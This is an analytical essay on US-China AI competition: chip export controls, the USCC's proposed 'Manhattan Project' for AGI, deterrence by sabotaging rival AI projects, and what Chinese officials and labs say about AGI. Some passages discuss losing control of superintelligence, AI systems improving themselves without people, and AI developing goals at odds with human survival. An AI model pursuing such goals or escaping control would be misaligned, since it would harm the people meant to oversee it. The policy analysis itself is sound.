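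A late 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times extends the argument to renting. It describes access through foreign data centres as a deliberate trade-off that drew Chinese demand away from Chinese chip factories and possibly let the United States see what the customers were doing. The access may plausibly have had those effects, but years of contradictory legal guidance make it less convincing that they were planned.

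Selling American chips to China would slow Huawei if Huawei has too few customers. But if it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, customers will buy everything it produces as well as the American chips. Current figures suggest a shortage of supply. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, 80,000 Hours reports, and Huawei has used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, or on slower substitutes. In these conditions, a large sale of H200s would mostly add to China's total computing power.

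The argument for selling is somewhat stronger over a longer period, because Huawei's shortage may not last and Chinese companies that get used to American chips now could keep using them after it ends. But keeping China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing's cooperation, and the policy works badly once Chinese officials recognize its aim. They told companies to hold off on buying the H200 in order to protect domestic chipmakers, which suggests that they also believe sales would maintain that dependence.

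The size of the gap in AI compute is the best evidence that the controls are denying compute to China. By the same account, the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China. The ratio in production is 50 to 1, and the difference between the two ratios gives a rough idea of how much the controls leak. If China had only the chips it made itself, and all American chips stayed at home, the gap in compute should be nearer 50 to 1. At 16 to 1, Chinese-made chips would supply about a third of China's compute (16 divided by 50). That fits 80,000 Hours' projection that American chips will provide about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027, although the comparison mixes a year's production with a stock built up over several years.

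Documented chip smuggling is small compared with the legal channels. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 0.6% of the number that Washington licensed for sale. Undetected smuggling could be many times larger. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI. Nvidia sells these cards mainly for gaming and design, and the purchases were legal because the cards fall just under the export limits.

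Enforcement can make a difference. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, or into rented servers that never left Malaysia. The column in the Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that the renewed controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. That judgement is early, since existing rental customers still have until February.

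Restricting sales to China also costs companies revenue. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, and ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from there. Amazon and others say they cannot get enough computing power, so American buyers could take many of the chips that Nvidia does not sell to China. Neither side offers evidence that ASML has similar replacement customers, so it is harder to ask the Dutch to accept the Match Act than to ask Nvidia to accept a chip ban.

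The evidence available at the end of 2026 favours denying China advanced chips for the next few years, while Huawei remains short of memory and chipmaking machines. The evidence for denial in the 2030s is much weaker. The evidence also concerns compute, whereas Sullivan wanted a lead in what compute makes possible. Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months on many tests, a much smaller gap than a 16-fold difference in computing power would suggest.

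## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the USCC proposed speeding up US development of AGI, a different approach from slowing China with chip controls. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which gave a bipartisan government body's support to an idea previously promoted mostly by essayists such as Aschenbrenner.

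### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to give the government the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally provides funds one year at a time, but a company that needs several years to build a data centre wants a customer who can commit for longer.

It also wanted the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". American law lets the government give some orders a priority rating, which means suppliers must fill them before ordinary orders. DX is the higher of the two ratings. Suppose Nvidia has promised its next 100,000 chips to cloud companies and the Pentagon then places a DX order for 30,000. Nvidia would have to fill the Pentagon's order first, leaving the cloud companies 70,000 until Nvidia made more.

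Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, explained the consequences in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The rating would put the government first in line for chips, time in existing data centres, AI models, training data and electrical transformers, though it would not let the government seize private property. Ball thought this came close to a command economy for anything AGI might need. The commission also did not define the limits of the "AI ecosystem". A priority rating works by making other buyers wait, so it becomes less useful as it covers more goods.

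The commission named no budget, lead agency or deadline. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who first proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios that they had left the design to the executive branch. He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as contracts with industry. On that reading, companies would keep building AI and the government would become a very large customer. This arrangement would differ greatly from the secret wartime sites associated with the name.

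The goal is unclear. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans, but also as ones that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that these standards conflict. A system that did every kind of mental work as well as a competent professional would meet the first standard, but it would not meet the second if even one living mathematician could still outdo it. Officials running the programme could therefore reach human-level AI and still have orders to keep going towards superintelligence, where losing control is a greater danger.

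### The evidence that China is racing

The recommendation belongs to a chapter on technology, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which also contains the commission's evidence on Chinese AI. The main items are these:

- China adopted its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the country's best Go player. In 2024 it added an "AI+" initiative to spread digital technology through the economy.
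- State-led investment in China's semiconductor industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a new fund had raised another $47.5 billion.
- Beijing aimed to raise national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.
- The government had put about $6.2 billion into a project to build data centres in western China, where land and energy are cheap, and other investors had added more than $28 billion.
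- About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models.
- Of almost 2,000 contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded between April and November 2020, 119 related directly to AI. The largest group was for autonomous vehicles.

This is good evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, but a government that wanted only better factories, its own chip industry and more capable drones would do the same things. The military contracts also predate ChatGPT by two years, and the commission warned readers to treat them as a dated snapshot. Lovely and Ball both searched the nearly 800-page report for AGI and found it only in the recommendation.

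Most of the chapter's evidence suggests that China was not close. Technology insiders told The New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more. The United States led in advanced chips, total compute and cloud services. The most worrying figures are about talent. China employed 12% of the world's elite AI researchers in 2022, up from under 3% in 2019, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%. A growing supply of talent increases what China could attempt, but it doesn't show what its leaders have chosen to do.

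Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, went further than the report. Anna Tong of Reuters quoted him in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* as saying that "China is racing towards AGI". He offered no evidence in the article, and Lovely got no answer when he asked for some. Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US government. Lovely complained that the claim went unchallenged in a short news story that would reach far more people than the report.

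The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex. But Kuiken's account makes it unlikely that the proposal was based on secret evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. He would not have needed to argue this if he already had such evidence.

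### Lovely, Gwern and Ball

Lovely argued that a commission calling for a wartime effort should have shown that China was racing toward AGI, though he did not claim that it wasn't. He pointed out that China's 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, which is not much above ordinary market forecasts and far below what one would expect from a country planning for AGI. He also found that the commission had made technical mistakes, such as calling OpenAI "a closed model", when it is a company, and referring to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed.

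The mistakes show weak technical editing and have no bearing on China's intentions. The 2017 plan is poor evidence for either side because it predates large language models. Lovely's historical comparison is more useful. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the United States built up its forces in response. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

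Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, added a report from China to Lovely's article. The physicist Steve Hsu, whom Gwern describes as a long-time believer in Chinese science, had recently met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. He found no interest in an AI arms race. He said the Chinese expected to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough and then sell the technology more cheaply. He also said nobody there would spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear support from the top.

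That is second-hand testimony from 2024, and CNAS's finding that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda suggests that it is dated. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a one-year lead over China in AGI, and that question still matters. China would then know that AGI was possible and would hurry to build its own. To keep its lead, Washington would have to cripple the Chinese programme by hacking, bombing or an international ban. If it were unwilling to do so, it would have a year of fast growth and then face a rival with the same technology. Gwern thought that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked something similar once they learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme. At least one of their scientists, Joseph Rotblat, did, and he left the project in late 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up.

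Ball objected to the form of the programme because a bomb is a single weapon, whereas AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which armies use everywhere without thinking of their best weapons as "electrical". A crash programme to acquire electricity would make little sense. The commission's own examples of military AI, such as drones that recognise targets, don't obviously need a general model.

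He also asked who would run it. The leading companies have different technical approaches, and someone would have to choose one approach or merge the companies, while the government was trying to break up Google and investigating several of the others. Many of their researchers are foreigners who might not get security clearance. It was also unclear whether the United States would win a race between state programmes. Ball quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and pool its chips there if its leaders decided to.

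Ball was less convincing on scale. He suspected that ever larger models would disappoint and doubted that anyone needed a $100 billion data centre. Two months later OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. But the plan gave more reason to ask, as Ball also had, what value the government would add, because private investors were ready to pay for much of what the commission wanted Congress to fund.

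### Acting without proof

The best argument for the proposal accepts that nobody has shown that China is racing to build AGI. Helberg told Tong that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. If AGI would do that, the United States cannot safely wait for proof that China is racing. A secret programme leaves few traces, intelligence agencies miss things, and an American response would take years. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb that never came close to existing, and few people think starting it was unreasonable. Kuiken made a version of this argument shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with the quality of its models, so his warning had some force.

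The argument works only if the American programme doesn't create the race it is meant to win. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that China is secretly racing, and that if it is, it has a 50% chance of winning against an unprepared United States. The risk of losing is then 10%. If an American crash programme cuts China's chance of winning to 20%, the risk falls to 4%. But if announcing the programme persuades Beijing to race, raising the chance of a Chinese programme from 20% to 80%, the risk is 16%, higher than if the United States had done nothing. With these numbers, the American programme reduces the risk only if the chance of China racing stays below 50%.

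Nobody knows the true figures. A government could limit China's reaction by working quietly through contracts and research funding, but the commission gave up that option by publicly comparing its plan to the atomic bomb. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. Most Americans would agree, but his answer assumes that a government can control AGI once it has it.

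### Deterrence by sabotage

Gwern's question leads to a more serious objection. If the winner would have to cripple its rival's programme in order to stay ahead, the rival can work this out too, and it has every reason to act first. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Coming from Schmidt, the NSCAI's former chair, it was striking. The argument has five steps:

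1. A state that alone controls superintelligence could dominate every other state. If it loses control of the system, everyone could suffer. A rival is in danger in both cases.
2. A rival that sees such a project coming will therefore try to stop it.
3. It has the means. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres that satellites can see and that depend on power and cooling. Spies can also recruit a company's staff or hack its networks.
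4. The rival can begin with espionage and covert tampering. If these fail, it can attack the power supply openly, and in the end it can bomb the data centres.
5. Each state knows that its own project is just as exposed, so neither makes an open bid for dominance.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's name for the threat that states will sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. They named it after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which threatens to destroy a country after it attacks. They still want the United States to compete by making more chips at home and using AI in its armed forces, and they object only to a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. To keep a crisis from escalating, they suggest that states make clear what would trigger sabotage and build data centres far from cities.

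Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals can see enough of each other's progress for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and watch construction sites, but they may miss a better algorithm that gets more out of the same hardware. CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can identify. A state with a poor view could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a company that was only training its next commercial product. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at AI systems that improve themselves by carrying out AI research without people. That line is sensible, but a company could cross it on its ordinary servers without any change visible by satellite.

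Sabotage may also do no more than delay a project, because a developer can keep copies of a model at several sites and restart the work. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear weapons effort into a larger and better hidden programme. A few months' delay might still matter a lot to a country that was only a few months behind. But if both sides expect attacks, they will hide and disperse their projects, which makes the first problem worse.

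The theory is weakest in a crisis. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was weeks away from superintelligence, they would have to decide quickly, on bad information, whether to sabotage it. Sabotage might succeed now but be hopeless a month later, when the new system could help to defend itself. Karl Mueller warned about this kind of preventive attack. Striking a data centre in Texas would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country even against a superintelligent rival. If both sides believed this, neither would have to strike. So the theory depends on leaders accepting the race view's claim that whoever comes first could dominate the rest.

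These doubts weaken the case for stable deterrence much more than they weaken the objection to a Manhattan Project. A public bid for AGI invites sabotage if sabotage works. Even if it doesn't, the bid gives China a reason to race, without the restraint that "Superintelligence Strategy" expected deterrence to provide.

In August 2026 CNAS advised the US government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China developed it first. An exercise would not commit the government to an attack, and it might well show officials that they have no good options. However, Chinese planners can also read the advice and rehearse attacks on American data centres. CNAS also called for diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda, and for a better system to track the inputs to AGI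 and the performance of frontier models. Better tracking would at least reduce the risk of a strike based on a mistake.

The possibility of theft weakens the case for racing to AGI. A trained model is a computer file, and one with a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If either side can copy the other's AGI, coming second is less of a disadvantage and there is less to gain from rushing to be first. Running a model takes chips, however, and the United States has far more of them than China, so a stolen model would be more useful to the United States. This favours guarding American laboratories and keeping the lead in chips over a crash programme. Yet the commission's AGI recommendation did not mention protecting models from theft.

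### What Washington did instead

Congress has not created the programme. The closest thing to it in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order describes the United States as being in a race for global technology dominance and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's content is quite different from that of the proposed programme.

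| | USCC proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI first | Use AI to speed up scientific discovery |
| Who leads | Left to the executive branch | The Energy Department, with its national laboratories |
| Main tools | Multiyear contracts and DX ratings | A shared platform of federal data, supercomputers and AI models |
| Money | New funding, amount not given | Whatever Congress has appropriated |

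The order directs the Energy Department to train scientific models on federal research data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. It gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show a working system on at least one of them. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. AI agents that automate research could eventually help to build better AI, so the mission has some relevance to AGI. But the order does not set AGI as a goal, and a government racing to build AGI would be unlikely to start with its national laboratories' data archives.

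Congress addressed AGI by name in the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must examine the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess adversaries' work in the field, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and oversee such systems, including how people could override them. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Congress therefore asked for an assessment of China's progress, which the USCC had not supplied, before funding a race to AGI.

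The commission itself soon moved on to other priorities, and its public campaign for a Manhattan Project stopped after one year. In November 2025, its top priority was to merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions into one agency, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The second priority is in a classified annex on competition in advanced technology, including AI, according to the Lokmat Times' copy of the same story. The public recommendations on technology in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) do not include AGI, though a secret recommendation on it is possible.

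The commission's 2025 report applied the proposal's reasoning to quantum computing, calling for a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that recommendation. To justify it, the commission wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes, and is probably hiding its best work. This is Kuiken's argument again, but the commission now labelled the claim as an assumption, so readers could judge it as one, which they could not do with Helberg's statement to Reuters.

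In 2025 the commission unexpectedly proposed that Washington replace foreign sales of certain advanced AI chips with cloud rentals, including to customers in China, with identity checks and reports of suspicious activity. American companies would keep the hardware and could cut off customers who misused it. But a year later the Commerce Department restricted large-scale renting to Chinese companies. The commission also asked for a task force on robots and other autonomous systems.

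The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to trained models. The report makes 30 recommendations, ten of them key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The commission wants Chinese open-weight models to undergo independent security tests and receive time-limited permits before anyone uses them in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need. That would write into law a condition much like the one the Commerce Department attached to H200 sales in January.

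Radio Free Asia's summary mentions neither AGI nor a Manhattan Project. A short summary could omit a minor reference, but probably not a renewed call for a crash programme. Kuiken, who wrote the proposal, had not lost influence in the meantime and was the commission's vice chair by 2026.

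## What China's government and laboratories say about AGI

Helberg gave no evidence for his claim that China is racing towards AGI, but Chinese officials and executives have published many statements that help to test it. The government's documents are mostly about spreading AI through the economy, but the heads of several leading companies say they want AGI, and some want superintelligence.

### One phrase with two meanings

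The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters mean "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer to human-level AI or to AI that does many different jobs, such as a chatbot.

Chinese scholars use the term 通用人工智能 both for technology that already exists and for something nobody has built. Su and Jia (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, use it in the first sense in an article on AI and nuclear analogies, which refers to breakthroughs in 通用人工智能 "represented by" large language models. Yao and Zhang (2024), of Fudan University, use it in the second sense when they write that the existential risk from AI depends on someone achieving 通用人工智能 or even superintelligence, and that obstacles remain. Their English abstract translates the term as "artificial general intelligence".

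The term 通用人工智能 can mean either human-level AI or general-purpose AI, which includes existing chatbots. Translating it as "AGI" every time would make a city's plan to help chatbot companies look like an AGI programme, but "general-purpose AI" would be wrong where the author means human-level AI. The surrounding text usually shows which meaning is intended. An official who wants a certain number of companies selling 通用人工智能 by next year is talking about existing products, while one who wants scientists to look for a path to it probably means human-level AI.

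References to superintelligence are easier to identify, because Chinese writers normally add a word for "super". Washington's looser use of "super intelligence" has made this term less clear too. China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that it "respects" the American wording, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement, so its polite response to the American wording is not evidence of China's goals.

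### What the government has asked for

The State Council, China's cabinet, mentioned general AI in its 2017 plan, in a list of topics for basic research. The list included mathematical models and theories of "data-driven" general AI, alongside subjects such as decision-making with incomplete information. The plan set targets for industry but no date or budget for general AI. By 2030 the State Council wanted the 1 trillion yuan AI industry that Lovely found unimpressive, plus 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) of related business.

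The phrase became much more common after ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 and to its risks. Local governments responded within weeks. In May, Beijing's city government published 21 measures to promote it, which used the phrase in both senses. Most of the measures were meant to help companies build and sell large language models, for example by pooling computing power and finding customers in medicine, finance and city administration. But one measure called for exploring new paths to general AI, including embodied AI, general-purpose agents and computing modelled on the brain, which implies that general AI had not yet been achieved.

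Other local plans involved more money but were less ambitious. In the same week, Shenzhen planned a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). In November 2023 Guangdong, the province around Shenzhen, set out to become a leader in 通用人工智能. It aimed to have an AI industry of more than 2,000 companies, worth over 300 billion yuan, by 2025. Guangdong's officials can hardly have expected human-level AI within two years, so they almost certainly used the term to mean the ordinary AI industry.

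The State Council's AI Plus initiative, from August 2025, is the clearest guide to national priorities. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) reports that the initiative aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure adoption, so China could meet both with today's models, and building the world's first AGI would not be enough if factories and hospitals were slow to use it.

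The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 continues in this direction. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that embodied AI is a major priority in the plan and a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all in semiconductors. Chan describes China's chip effort as "Manhattan Project-like", the same term that the USCC used for the AGI programme it wanted in the United States.

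The integrated national computing network that the Party and the State Council called for in guidelines in October 2026 would, like chips, be useful for nearly everything, including AGI. A week later, the network scientist Liu Yunjie argued in the Party journal *Qiushi* for a "high-speed rail" of computing power linking data centres across the country. According to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, he cited tests in which training a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training it at one site. If that result holds for very large models, Beijing could one day combine scattered chips for a single training run. On the day the article came out, however, President Xi visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia and warned against disorderly expansion. His warning suggests that he is not in a hurry to reach AGI, since a leader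 who was would be more likely to push for faster construction.

China's leaders think they are in a race over AI. Their worry is about power in general, and existing AI systems were enough to provoke it. Yu Xiaohui, who runs a government research academy, wrote in a *Qiushi* essay in May 2026 that Xi has twice chaired Politburo study sessions on AI. A month earlier, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named the technology contest between great powers as one of six categories of threat to China. He also pointed to the use of AI to recognise targets and support decisions in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, according to Trivium China (2026).

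### What company leaders say

Executives are much less cautious. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first aim. That September, at the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud business, he said AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point. He said the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans in every respect. The cloud business sells the computing power that such a project would need.

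DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. In November 2025, his colleague Chen Deli told a state-backed internet conference that AI could eliminate most jobs in the next 10 to 20 years and shake society to its foundations, according to Vedomosti. He also wanted AI companies to warn people which occupations would go first.

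Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, in 2023 to reach AGI. He named three milestones: models that can handle very long texts, models that understand the world through several senses, and a general design that can keep improving itself without human input. The third is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has called this "a very plain idea", according to the LessWrong essay *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

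The most detailed statement comes from Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In an internal letter of 11 July 2026 he defined AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, a Korean account of the letter, describes four lines of work:

- models that can plan and carry out tasks lasting weeks, months or even years
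- fully autonomous agents, leading to what Tang calls a "No Person Company"
- models that write their own code, produce their own training data and train themselves
- safety built into the model's basic values, including loyalty to national law

Tang said that Zhipu would spend two years pursuing AGI directly, without chasing short-term profit. In the article, the two years are the length of this company plan, although OhmyNews wrote in a heading that AGI is two years away. Tang's definition of AGI is also far more demanding than the usual one and is closer to superintelligence.

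He thinks superintelligence could come even if individual models never got better than people. Drawing on work by Google DeepMind, he supposes that the number of human-level AI systems running at once grows tenfold a year, from an implied 1,000 to 100 million after five years. Because these systems would share the same underlying model and freely copy what they learned, he argues, the group would be equivalent to a superintelligence. More efficient models would provide some of that 100,000-fold increase, but the rest would have to come from more chips, which is a serious difficulty for a Chinese company.

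Tang believes that American companies are building clusters of a million chips or more so that their models can train themselves. Zhipu wants its own next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that in September 2026 a group of Chinese researchers posted a paper that sorts self-improving systems into five levels, from mostly human-led development to AI that improves its own methods of improvement. The researchers hope that automation will hold down the rising cost of building models, which would help laboratories short of money and chips. They also admit that developing such systems could take enormous computing power.

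The experiments so far are modest. In one, an AI system spent four rounds trying ways to train a language model with 30 billion parameters, and slightly improved the model's test scores. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI producing ever better AI by itself was "nonsense". That is too strong, since American companies say they now hand much of their AI research to their models, but it is a fair warning against treating Tang's plan as a description of what Zhipu can do.

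### Words and resources

Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent around $80 billion in 2025, and according to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba is among the richest Chinese developers, so the gap is wider for Chinese startups.

Chinese laboratories are also small. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She also says that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and give researchers less freedom to try new ideas because they are short of compute. Headcount is an imperfect measure, since DeepSeek has done a lot with few people. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model in the world at its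 release, according to Chen and Gu (2026) in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, though the largest model isn't necessarily the most capable.

Zhipu's promises are the hardest to reconcile with its accounts. In the letter, Tang announces spending on the order of 10 billion yuan on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was about 312 million yuan, so the promised spending equals some 32 years of revenue at that level. The company's market value has risen about thirteenfold since its stock market listing, which makes it easier to raise money and gives its founder a reason to keep investors excited.

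Some Chinese researchers openly acknowledge that China trails the United States. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said American laboratories could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. Lin's assessment is more informative than Wu's speech because he had nothing to gain from giving it.

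Qian thinks Americans often mistake ambitions for achievements when they read Chinese policy documents. Company statements are easy to misread in the same way, but they are still good evidence of what the companies want. Tang, Wu, Liang and Yang have all named AGI as a goal, and have hired people and released models in pursuit of it. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with far fewer resources than their American rivals.

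### Is China racing?

Chan told the House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI". He said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in industry, health care, science and government, and are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical machines at the same time. On a Brookings podcast in June, he said the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but AGI is not their overriding aim.

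Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably could not reach it alone. They saw no sign of a large state AGI project. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng mocks the American pursuit of AGI as a quest for divine enlightenment, but he wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst at the German institute MERICS, writes in her introduction to the essay that Xi's belief in AI as a cure for the country's problems is "no less messianic" than the American belief in superintelligence.

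CNAS is less sure than Chan. In August 2026, it concluded that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim. It drew on four ways of interpreting events in China and found that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. It leaves open whether AGI will ever become the guiding aim. CNAS and Chan mostly agree about the present, but they differ in how much weight they give to how China's priorities are changing, and CNAS had four more months of evidence.

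American intelligence agencies made a broader claim in their annual threat assessment of March 2025, judging that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. All of these analysts could accept that, because a country can gain a great deal of influence without reaching AGI first by selling cheap, useful AI to the rest of the world, as Di recommends.

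There is a reasonable case, based on China's companies, that the country is racing to build AGI or soon will be. Several of the best Chinese laboratories aim to build AGI, local state funds have invested in Zhipu, and the Party can pressure any firm in the country. So it may not matter much that the State Council has set no AGI target. The government didn't plan DeepSeek's success, but it embraced the company afterwards. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that once the Party "wakes up to AGI" it has a clear path to being competitive, unless American laboratories become much harder to steal from.

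Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and applications partly to policy and partly to shortages of compute and capital. A company that builds small, cheap models because it can't get chips may build large ones once it can get them. If shortages explain most of the difference between China and the US, China's priorities could change quickly as its chip industry grows.

Secrecy is a further reason for doubt. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the advanced chipmaking machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had been running for months, and most outside analysts had thought such a machine was much further off. China can evidently hide its progress on a large technical project, but its leaders had said for years that they wanted the country to make its own advanced chips. A national goal is harder to hide, since thousands of officials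 and managers have to learn of it before they can work towards it.

A secret AGI project would also need compute, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China. If Beijing gave every AI chip in the country to one laboratory, it would have about a quarter as much compute as an American company that controlled a quarter of the US total. The project would also be hard to keep secret, because Chinese banks, hospitals and app developers would notice losing their supply of chips. A smaller project would be easier to hide but much less likely to win.

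The public evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports Chan's view of the government's present policy, but it is a much weaker guide to future policy. Helberg's sentence did not distinguish between Chinese companies and the state. "China is racing towards AGI" fairly describes what some of the companies are trying to do, but it is a poor description of what the state has organised.

### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

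On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion". In English, the term means a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. According to jacquesthibs, the article warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

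The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, is also hard to translate. Some Chinese readers take it in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", such as a sudden surge in what AI can do. Researchers who mean the runaway process usually write 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb exploding. But a surge in useful abilities would not obviously threaten human survival, so the warning about goals supports the stronger translation, "intelligence explosion".

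It is disputed whether the article signals a change of policy. It appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI guardrails, so Beijing may have been preparing its public for an agreement. It may also reflect the journal's own view. *Qiushi* prints many kinds of article. Chen's, in April, was by the minister in charge of state security, while Liu's was one engineer's proposal for a computer network. The November article did not call for slowing down.

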